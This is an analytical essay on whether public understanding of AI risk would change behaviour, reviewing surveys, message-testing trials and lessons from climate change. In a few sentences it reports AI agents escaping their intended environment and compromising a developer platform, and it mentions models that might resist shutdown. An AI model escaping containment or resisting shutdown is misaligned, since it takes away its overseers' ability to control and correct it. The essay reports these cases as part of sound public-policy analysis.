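# Would an accurate public understanding of AI risk change what people do, and what could ordinary people do about it?

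## What the question asks, and the steps from understanding to effect

Artificial intelligence (AI) could harm people in many ways, from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent the worst of these harms. Most of its writing is about machines, companies and laws, and less is about the lay public, meaning people who neither work on AI nor hold office. But these people vote, buy products, live near data centres, write to representatives and sometimes protest. If most of them had a broadly correct picture of the risks of advanced AI, would they act differently, and would their actions change what companies and governments do?

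The two questions need separate answers. Millions of people in a country could understand AI risk well and do nothing about it, or millions could act while everyone in power ignores them.

For a long time, hardly anyone in the field asked either question. Early AI safety work was aimed at researchers and officials, and the usual career advice was to join a technical team at an AI company or university, or to take a policy job in government or at a think tank. That was reasonable while the danger was speculative and nobody could say what a good law would contain. By about 2025, with AI products in daily use, writers on the field's online forums had begun to ask what an average person could do. They suggested learning the basics, talking to friends, giving money, or joining a protest, partly because they thought everyone should have a say in a technology that changes their lives, and partly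 because they hoped many small contributions would add up. Others warned that newly alarmed amateurs could end up funding work that speeds up the AI race, spreading fear about harmless uses of AI, or approaching politicians so clumsily that it might be better not to approach them at all. Some forum writers later argued that the specialists themselves were neglecting politics, even though it had become much clearer what a useful law might look like.

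### What an accurate understanding contains

Non-experts have an accurate high-level understanding of AI risk if they are broadly right about what could go wrong, how serious it could be, how far experts disagree and who makes the decisions. They don't need to know the technical details. People can know that smoking causes cancer, and stop, without knowing how tobacco smoke damages a cell.

The main harms from AI are misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and disruption of work. Misuse is deliberate, and MIT Sloan, the business school, gives hacking, designing biological weapons and deploying autonomous weapons as examples. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a limited case in which AI agents at OpenAI, the company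 behind ChatGPT, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier AI. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them.) Concentration of power means that whoever controls the strongest systems gains a lasting hold over an economy, an army or an electorate. Disruption of work, the most familiar of the four, means that jobs disappear faster than people can find new ones.

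An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. The cause people discuss most is loss of control over AI, but an engineered pandemic could also cause such an outcome.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how serious experts judge the risks to be. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 specialists from many countries rated 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, the panel gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Assuming practical countermeasures, five still passed that mark: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction,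 because the study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

An accurate understanding also includes how well the remedies work. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and monitor them in use. These methods help but don't guarantee safety. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems.

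A few companies and governments make the main decisions about frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned, develop much of it, along with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The American and Chinese governments have the most direct power over these developers. The number of actors may grow. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

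The Delphi panel judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to the risks it rated, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for addressing them. The main practical question is therefore whether users and the public can influence what developers and governments do.

### What AI researchers expect

Neither doom nor safety is certain, but in the autumn of 2026 it was easier to be wrongly certain of doom. That September Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Prominent researchers backed him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a long-standing figure in AI safety, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible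 loss of control in the very near term. A reader of that week's headlines could have concluded that the whole field expects AI to kill everyone.

Most AI researchers, when asked, name something other than existential risk as their main worry about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. An open question asked what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Overall, 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or matched the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater. The comparison is loose because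 the researchers were a global group and the public sample was national. Still, it suggests that a public that came to share the researchers' outlook would not become more alarmed across the board.

The 3% is easy to over-read because it shows how many respondents named the risk as their top worry, not how likely they think it is. A homeowner can worry most about the mortgage and still insure against fire. The team also counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and about the eventual disempowerment of humans (1%) separately. Karanam, who did most of the coding, grants in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this makes the figure incomplete. Only 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, and the responses that the team analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed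 out that the answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Another survey did ask for probabilities. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and paid those who took part; 2,778 replied, or 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% under one of four wordings. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method reports that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought produced the same median of 5%.

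Apart from who replied, there is the question of whether anyone can know such a number. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the figures people in the industry quote. Both are probably right, and AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough. The survey still supports a more modest claim that is worth knowing, which is that at least half of a large group of AI researchers gave odds of one in twenty or worse when asked directly.

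It is less clear why researchers differ so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI experts knew the central ideas of AI safety and found that many had had little exposure to them. It may be that unworried experts have not encountered the arguments, or that the arguments circulate mainly among people already inclined to accept them. Expectations about the technology also matter. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of other researchers. The survey did not define the term, which roughly means AI as capable as people across most tasks.

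Opinion may also have moved since 2024. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone can hold that view and still think extinction unlikely, since a small chance of losing everything is a reason for caution. An accurate belief would therefore include that extinction is possible, that many researchers think it unlikely, that a minority thinks it likely enough to outweigh every other concern, that nobody can calculate the odds, and that several lesser harms are more probable.

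### Six steps from belief to lower risk

Between a correct belief in somebody's head and a safer world lie several steps, and each can fail on its own.

1. Belief: a person accepts the broad picture as true.
2. Concern: the person minds about it, and does not merely assent when a pollster asks.
3. Salience: the issue carries weight when the person decides how to vote or act, in competition with prices, health care and everything else.
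4. Action: the person does something that costs time, money or convenience.
5. Response: a company, parliament, council, regulator or court decides something differently as a result.
6. Lower risk: the new decision makes serious harm from AI less likely.

Belief looks like the smallest obstacle, at least in the United States. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents to a September 2026 poll saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Between belief and the fourth step is the belief–action gap, the difference between accepting that a risk is serious and doing something about it that requires sacrifice. Salience is the hardest part of this gap to measure. Gallup's March 2026 list of sixteen national worries did not include AI, which SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog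 essay on the gap, treats as significant. But Gallup wrote the list, so the omission is weak evidence about what respondents would have chosen.

The last two steps get less attention than they deserve. A company can respond to a campaign with a promise that it later drops. A government can pass a law that sends risky work abroad or addresses only a small harm. Belief in the danger can even speed up the AI race, if citizens conclude that their own country should win it.

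A simple product gathers the steps together:

total effect = people reached × share who act × effect per action

The number of people reached represents belief. The share who act depends on concern, salience and willingness to give something up, and the effect per action covers both the institution's response and how that response changes the risk. In an invented example, a campaign explains AI risk accurately to 10 million people, 1% of them write to a representative, and each letter raises the chance of a useful law by one in ten million. The 100,000 letters together raise the chance by one percentage point, which is a good result for a campaign. If only one person in ten thousand writes, the 1,000 letters raise it by a hundredth of a point, and reaching ten times as many people would increase that to only a tenth of a point. If the law doesn't make AI safer, the effect on risk is zero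 however many people write.

Multiplying the factors simplifies real cases. The share who act should include only people who would not have acted otherwise. An increase in one factor can also reduce another. Signing a petition is easy, so many people sign and each signature counts for little, while a difficult act attracts few people but may impress an official more. Effects can be sudden, too. Ten thousand letters may change nothing while a legislator's vote is secure, but a few hundred may be enough once it is in doubt. A campaign with any factor near zero will still have little effect, and the product is useful for spotting such campaigns.

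### The collective action problem

A person can believe the risk is real, care about it and still do nothing because of a collective action problem, in which many people would gain if all acted but each has little reason to act alone. A law that makes AI safer protects people whether or not they campaigned for it. The letter-writer in the example above gives up half an hour for a one in ten million chance of making the difference. If the law would be worth $10 to her, her expected personal gain is a ten-thousandth of a cent, which is too little to justify writing the letter out of self-interest alone.

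The calculation changes if she counts the benefit to other people. If the law is worth $10 to each of 50 million inhabitants, the same letter has an expected value of $50, a decent return on half an hour. So whether action is rational depends a good deal on whether people act for themselves or for everyone, and on whether they trust the estimate of their own tiny influence. Higher stakes strengthen the argument for acting on behalf of others but add little to the selfish one, because even a very large personal loss is small when multiplied by one in ten million.

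Companies face the same kind of trap. *Pacing the Frontier* stated that each company and each country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. Its signatories included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Governments face the trap too. Axios reported that the US Treasury's position in September 2026 was that America cannot pause because China will not. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations the same month, judged that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though rival company heads were now asking for one.

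A binding rule removes the penalty for restraint by restraining everyone. A conditional promise also removes it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, suggests that researchers at the leading laboratories pledge to walk out only once enough of their colleagues elsewhere have pledged too, so that nobody gives up a job for nothing. An elected government could impose a binding rule on companies, but the lay public would first have to overcome its own collective action problem and press for one as voters.

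It is sensible to leave much of the work on AI risk to specialists, who know more and can do it full time. A lawyer drafts a better bill than a crowd does, and a donor can pay for her time. But some acts can't be delegated. Nobody can cast a second vote on behalf of a busy neighbour, and where the law caps gifts to candidates, one rich supporter cannot lawfully replace a thousand modest donors. Members of parliament listen to constituents partly because they are constituents, so an expert from another town can't fully take their place. People can rely on a group they trust to advise them what to do, but they must still vote, give or contact their representative themselves. Many other causes may also need people to act themselves, and an evening spent on one is not available for the rest.

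### Whether insiders decide alone

Many people who follow AI closely think that the public can only watch. A few thousand people, mostly employees of frontier companies plus some officials and military officers, choose which models to train, which tests to run and when to release. They make these choices in private and within months, while a law takes years. Outsiders can't observe a training run or vote on one. Even the insiders seem to have little room to change course. If chief scientists must ask a government for the means to slow down, a customer is unlikely to slow AI development by canceling a subscription. The government they asked also sees itself as competing in the race. Most of the world's people have no vote in either the United States or China, so they have little influence however well they understand the risk.

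The contrary view is that the public has influence because insiders depend on it. Companies need customers, investors, staff, land, electricity and permits, and ordinary people or their local representatives can withhold several of these. Officials need votes. On this view, the employees' statement is evidence of public influence, because its signatories turned to a government, and an elected government has reason to care what voters reward and punish. An executive who wants to slow down but is afraid to do it alone may even welcome pressure if it falls on every rival at once. The public can also demand safety checks without understanding the technology, just as air passengers can insist that someone inspect a wing whose condition they can't judge themselves.

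If the sceptics are right, public campaigns will win only minor concessions, such as a refused building or an apologetic statement, while training and release go ahead as planned. Their opponents expect campaigns to also shift some decisions about training and release in the direction people asked for.

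## What happens when people are told about AI risk

People have to learn and care about AI risk before they can put pressure on anyone. Researchers have tested these early steps by giving people a talk, an article, a headline or a slogan about AI and then asking for their views. The answers usually shift in the direction of the message. It is much less clear whether people then do anything, because almost all of these studies measured opinions. Only one counted a political act, signing a petition.

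### A talk at Harvard and three minutes of reading

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's anonymous answers from before and after the talk.

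Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who completed both surveys. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which they report, using the midpoints, as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people cross a boundary. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

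People who had heard little about the subject moved most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Ten experts are too few to support a conclusion, and only two of them changed their odds. Before the talk, newcomers to the arguments gave about the same odds as people who knew them well. Afterwards, the newcomers tended to give higher odds than the people who knew the subject best. This would be odd if the newcomers had only learned what the others already knew. Perhaps an hour of argument raises people's odds and further reading partly lowers them again, but Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again later.

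The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend, and that some may have felt social pressure to report more worry afterwards. There was no comparison group, and Soares helped write the evaluation of his own talk. Nobody recorded whether audience members later wrote to a representative, gave money or joined anything.

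The talk also moved people further from what AI researchers believe. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher answered 5%. The audience's answer was ten times higher before the talk and rose after it. Part of the gap must come from the added assumption that nobody restrains the companies, which the surveyed researchers did not have to make. Still, a listener could have left more worried but no better informed about how far experts disagree.

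Reading can produce a similar result much faster. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of how AI can pursue goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old that illustrates superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or a story in which humans gradually lose control. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

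These percentages deserve little weight. Wilson didn't measure anyone's opinion before the reading. He asked people right afterward whether the text had changed their minds, and offered three grades of "more" but only one of "less", so participants who wanted to be helpful could easily tell which answer he hoped for. No group read something unrelated for comparison, twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, and he had picked texts he already knew to be persuasive. The story about losing control scored highest, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. The pilot does suggest that few people react against the subject when they first encounter it, since only 2% said the reading had made them less concerned.

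### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using a much stronger design than Wilson's. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of harm today, or a benefit.

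In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants in the United States and Britain more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, even when headlines about extinction had made them more afraid of it.

Survey respondents can add a new worry and keep all their old ones, but a parliament with limited time or a foundation with a limited budget can't take on a new concern without giving less to others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the human traits that people attribute to AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that individuals get distracted, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and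 regulators' attention as an open question. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook well-documented harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's result on salience calls for the same caution. They measured concern, so extinction and present harms could still compete when people have to choose what to act on. Their participants also saw only headlines. A person who reads about AI risk for a year might become bored, fatalistic or deeply committed, and an experiment that lasts minutes can't detect any of these changes.

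### Rising awareness and falling concern

Repeated surveys can track opinion over years, but they can't isolate what caused a change. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk) is part of a series of such surveys. The organisation recruits 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asks them to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. The question doesn't mention AI, but the share who listed it rose from 7% in the first survey in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

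The Observatory counts people as "aware" if AI or something close to it appears among their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. This definition excludes someone who knows the arguments well but ranks AI fourth, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and it includes someone who writes "robots" with a film in mind.

When the Existential Risk Observatory published the 24% figure, readers objected that people may know the claims about AI and simply consider other risks more likely, and that two people who give AI the same rank may assign it very different odds. The Observatory's author agreed in principle but doubted that this mattered much, because very few people have three other serious extinction worries. That reply is not very convincing, because respondents were asked for three events, and most people can name three if they have to. The author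 had also tried asking for probabilities directly, and found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk.

The author calls the method rough and does not consider the exact percentages very meaningful. Some participants don't take the questions seriously, and others contradict themselves. With 300 respondents, a result of 34% also has a margin of error of about five percentage points, even if Prolific's members perfectly represented the country. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't. Chance can't explain the whole rise from 7%, though a change in who signs up to Prolific might explain some of it. The author suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems escaping control caused the latest jump.

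Concern may instead have fallen over part of this period. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A technology founder reports in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that Seismic found concern about loss of control over AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

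There is some reason to doubt this fall. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Seismic survey, and Trippenbach and Scala both work for Seismic. Yet it reports that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey. It describes only one round of fieldwork, in June 2025, so the earlier figure of 67% probably comes from a different survey, which may have worded the question differently or covered other countries. If so, the 31-point difference might not reflect a fall in concern.

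Even if the fall is real, it doesn't contradict the Observatory's rising series. The Observatory counts Americans who think of AI unprompted when the subject is extinction. Seismic's figure counts people in five countries who express concern after a pollster raises the subject of losing control. In a group of a hundred people, for example, 67 might say they are concerned when asked, although only 12 would have thought of the danger unprompted. Two years later, 36 might say they are concerned, and 24 would have thought of it unprompted. Both trends would then hold in the same group, because much of the early concern was a reaction to the question.

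If something like this happened, it could be good news for campaigners, since people who raise a subject unprompted are presumably more likely to act on it than people who agree with a pollster. The dates also matter, because Seismic's survey took place more than a year before the Observatory's latest one and before the American poll of September 2026 on whether AI could destroy humanity. Neither trend measures what people do. The Observatory expects higher awareness to make regulation more likely, and reports that people who are aware often support drastic measures such as a government-mandated pause, but this too is an opinion given in a survey.

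### Which messages people find compelling

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They used a polling technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which each respondent sees four messages and picks the most and least compelling. Each respondent did this 15 times with different random sets, seeing each message a little over three times on average. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

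Messages about jobs scored highest. Children came second, and all the messages on that theme did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

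MaxDiff makes respondents choose between messages, which avoids the common survey problem of people approving of everything. But it produces only a ranking, which would have a top and a bottom whether all of the messages or none of them would get people to contact their representatives. Nobody in the test signed, sent or paid anything. When Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children "mobilize" people, they mean that respondents found messages about those topics more compelling than the other messages.

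Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt the result for jobs in particular. Participants cared deeply about work, but they rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first but lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

Three messages are also too few to judge a theme with confidence. One unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and without it the theme's score was neutral. Different messages about extinction might have done better, but the theme scored so poorly that better wording alone seems unlikely to bring it to the top. A ranking by average appeal can also hide a committed minority. If one person in fifty responds to a message about extinction by campaigning every weekend, and the other forty-nine ignore it, the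 message will score badly but may still build a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that people already active in AI safety are unusual in that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

The team also looked for people who might be easiest to mobilise, sorting respondents to Seismic's five-country survey into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and society. Two groups stood out because they worry about AI and also tend to vote, sign petitions or protest. One consists of educated city dwellers who use AI eagerly and fear that it could soon do their jobs. Members of the other are somewhat older and better off, and worry less about their own work than about the world future generations will live in. Together the two groups represent about 51 million people in the five countries. However, their civic habits concern politics in general, so it is a guess that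 they would respond to a campaign on AI.

Google searches show a similar difference in interest. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low even at their peak in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports linked the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, to his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. People made these searches without a pollster prompting them, but a search takes seconds, and many of those searching may have been curious rather than concerned.

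### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, from social psychology, reminders of death make people anxious, and they cope by dismissing the reminder or clinging harder to what they already believe. If this is right, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention, but most of them then push the thought away.

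People also underestimate how fast a quantity grows if it keeps doubling, which is called exponential growth bias. Something that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year, and even people who have heard of the bias tend to guess far too low. If AI systems begin to improve their successors, progress could accelerate exponentially, and a forecast of this will seem like fantasy to many readers.

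The last is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to one's own life. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas plenty of people have lost a job or worried about a child. (The founder's essay describes the third barrier differently, as the need for a story to have a hero and someone to rescue. That is a reasonable idea, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not propose it.)

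All three explanations are borrowed from other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Some of their own material also fits badly with the first explanation, that people avoid the subject of death. The public didn't turn away from stories about teenagers' suicides, or from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues say the film was an exception because people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But if familiarity is enough to overcome the avoidance of death, unfamiliarity must be the more important barrier, and it could weaken as people see real AI systems slip out of control. That would explain the Observatory's jump in 2026, after months of such news, though other causes could explain it too.

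A simpler explanation is that many people have heard the warning and think it is probably wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research in which both experts and the public judged catastrophic outcomes from AI unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the chance of losing her job at 30% isn't biased if a message about jobs interests her more. She may still be neglecting a small chance of an enormous loss, but a campaigner who wants to change her mind needs arguments and evidence, not a less frightening slogan.

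### Signatures on a real petition

One trial did count a political act. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, had noticed that polls show majorities for stronger regulation but few people campaign for it. Its funding request on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, calls this the "mobilization gap". The group proposed to show people different harms from AI and measure both what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

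The founder's essay, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports a randomised, preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults, dated March 2026. Participants read about the harms of AI, and researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

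The index looks like a relative scale, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted, or that a text about extinction produces a seventh as many signatures as one about the environment. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, whatever they had read. It shows that many people will sign a petition at the end of a study about the harms of AI, but by itself it can't show which harm made them sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything. A campaign should expect a lower rate outside the study, because it first has to get busy people to read the text.

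Extinction came last in both the British trial and the American message test, despite their different methods. Jobs came first in the United States but in the middle in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental messages, so nobody knows whether these would have beaten jobs among Americans. The essay treats packed town meetings about data centres as confirmation of the British result, but the residents at those meetings also have their own water supply and electricity bills to protect.

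The researchers reportedly found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the people who get angry may be the ones who were already inclined to sign, in which case campaigners would achieve less by making everyone else angry than the finding suggests. People also acted more readily on current harms and on harms to others, especially those they feel responsible for.

None of these experiments measured whether people sent letters, gave money or attended meetings, which all require more effort or commitment than signing something. The evidence also comes from a handful of rich democracies, so how people in India, Brazil or Nigeria would respond to the same messages is largely unknown. Trippenbach and colleagues call for research in such countries, where people's experience of technology and politics may be quite different.

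### Accuracy and motivation

A campaign that followed these rankings and talked about jobs, children and the environment would not badly misinform its supporters, since the experts in the Delphi study put environmental harm, inequality and unemployment among the more likely catastrophes. But it would leave out much of what worries specialists. When each expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* chose three of the 24 risks as top concerns, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 24% chose the centralisation of power. Disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities each drew about 22%. Picking at random would have given every risk 12.5%, so the experts' worries were widely spread, and no single message could represent them.

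A campaign about extinction may also leave people with an inaccurate view of the risk. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments as well as the case for alarm, and its median estimate was still 70%, assuming nobody restrains the companies. Most AI researchers would consider that much too high, although a minority would not. A campaign could avoid the problem by explaining that researchers disagree and that their median answer was 5%, but that is hard to fit into a slogan.

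Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending inaccuracy. They advise campaigners to use the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. They acknowledge that Adam Raine's death may lead people to think such cases are more common than they are, but they value stories like his for making AI a more prominent issue, regardless of how common the harm is. Even a completely true story can give the public a wrong idea of how often such harm occurs.

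There is still a serious case for starting with everyday harms. People in the five countries Seismic surveyed ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs, 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents about their child falling in love with an AI. A campaign that starts with these concerns has a large audience from the first day, including people who think talk of extinction is hype and would never join a movement to prevent it.

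Rules that people demand for everyday reasons may also help with larger dangers. A law to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm could require companies to test their models before release and let independent auditors check the results. Once a regulator has trained staff and a legal right to inspect models, it can also test whether they resist shutdown or help people make biological weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting programme. The founder's essay gives the example of Molly Russell, whose father spoke publicly after her death about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Britain later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the harm that first drew attention.

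But people who become concerned about AI through everyday harms may demand the wrong remedies. A resident who wants a data centre out of her valley gets her way if the company builds it in the next one, where the same chips will train the same model. A parent may be content with an age limit on chatbots. Both remedies are reasonable responses to the original harms, but they leave loss of control as likely as before. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at shallow measures, such as age restrictions and symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving any regulator new abilities. They also warn that the industry could portray the campaigns as a moral panic.

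The founder proposes that the public make the issue impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. This is sensible, since few voters could draft a testing requirement. But a legislator who faces angry parents will look for the easiest measure that satisfies them. If the parents don't know what testing before release is for, they won't notice when the legislator drops it from the bill. So even though people may not need an accurate understanding of AI risk to start acting, they need a fairly good one to judge whether the resulting law gives them what they need.

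A campaign could try to do both by starting with a child's chatbot and then explaining why companies can't fully control any of their models. The essay's author hopes that an engaged public can be taught this way, but admits that the link from narrow harms to the governance of frontier AI is the least proven part of the argument. Hoes and Gilardi's result is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people can take on a new worry about AI without dropping an old one. But their participants read about extinction and kept their everyday worries, while the campaign would need people with everyday worries to take on larger ones.

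An experiment could test how different messages about AI affect what people ask of their representatives. Researchers could randomly give people an everyday message, a warning about extinction, a balanced account of the risks and of expert disagreement, or something unrelated to AI. They would then count the letters each group sends and read what the letters request. Suppose the everyday message produced five times as many letters as the balanced account, but only one in ten of them asked for anything that would make frontier AI safer. The balanced account would still produce more of these requests if more than half of its letters made one.

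## Climate change: how far belief in a risk changes behaviour

Nobody has yet recorded what people do after a whole country comes to accept the dangers of AI, so the best available comparison is climate change. It is a worldwide danger that most people accept is real, and psychologists have studied for years what those people do about it. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) cites polls from eleven countries in which between 71% (Indonesia) and 88% (Brazil) of people thought that humans were at least partly causing climate change.

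### The information deficit idea

Researchers found that people who knew more about climate change were only slightly more likely to believe in it, and that people who believed in it were only slightly more likely to do anything about it. This led them to doubt the information deficit model, which scientists and campaigners have often assumed. According to this model, people ignore a danger because they lack facts about it, and experts can fix this by supplying the facts. The model is right at least that people can't act on a danger they have never heard of.

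Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. They measured how strongly belief in climate change was correlated with other factors, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 with how much people thought they knew, 0.25 with their tested knowledge, 0.30 with support for a left-leaning party and 0.37 with trust in scientists. In American studies, Democrats and independents who said they knew more also believed more in climate change, but there was almost no such link among Republicans. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that facts alone can convert only so many sceptics, because people interpret evidence to fit their political loyalties.

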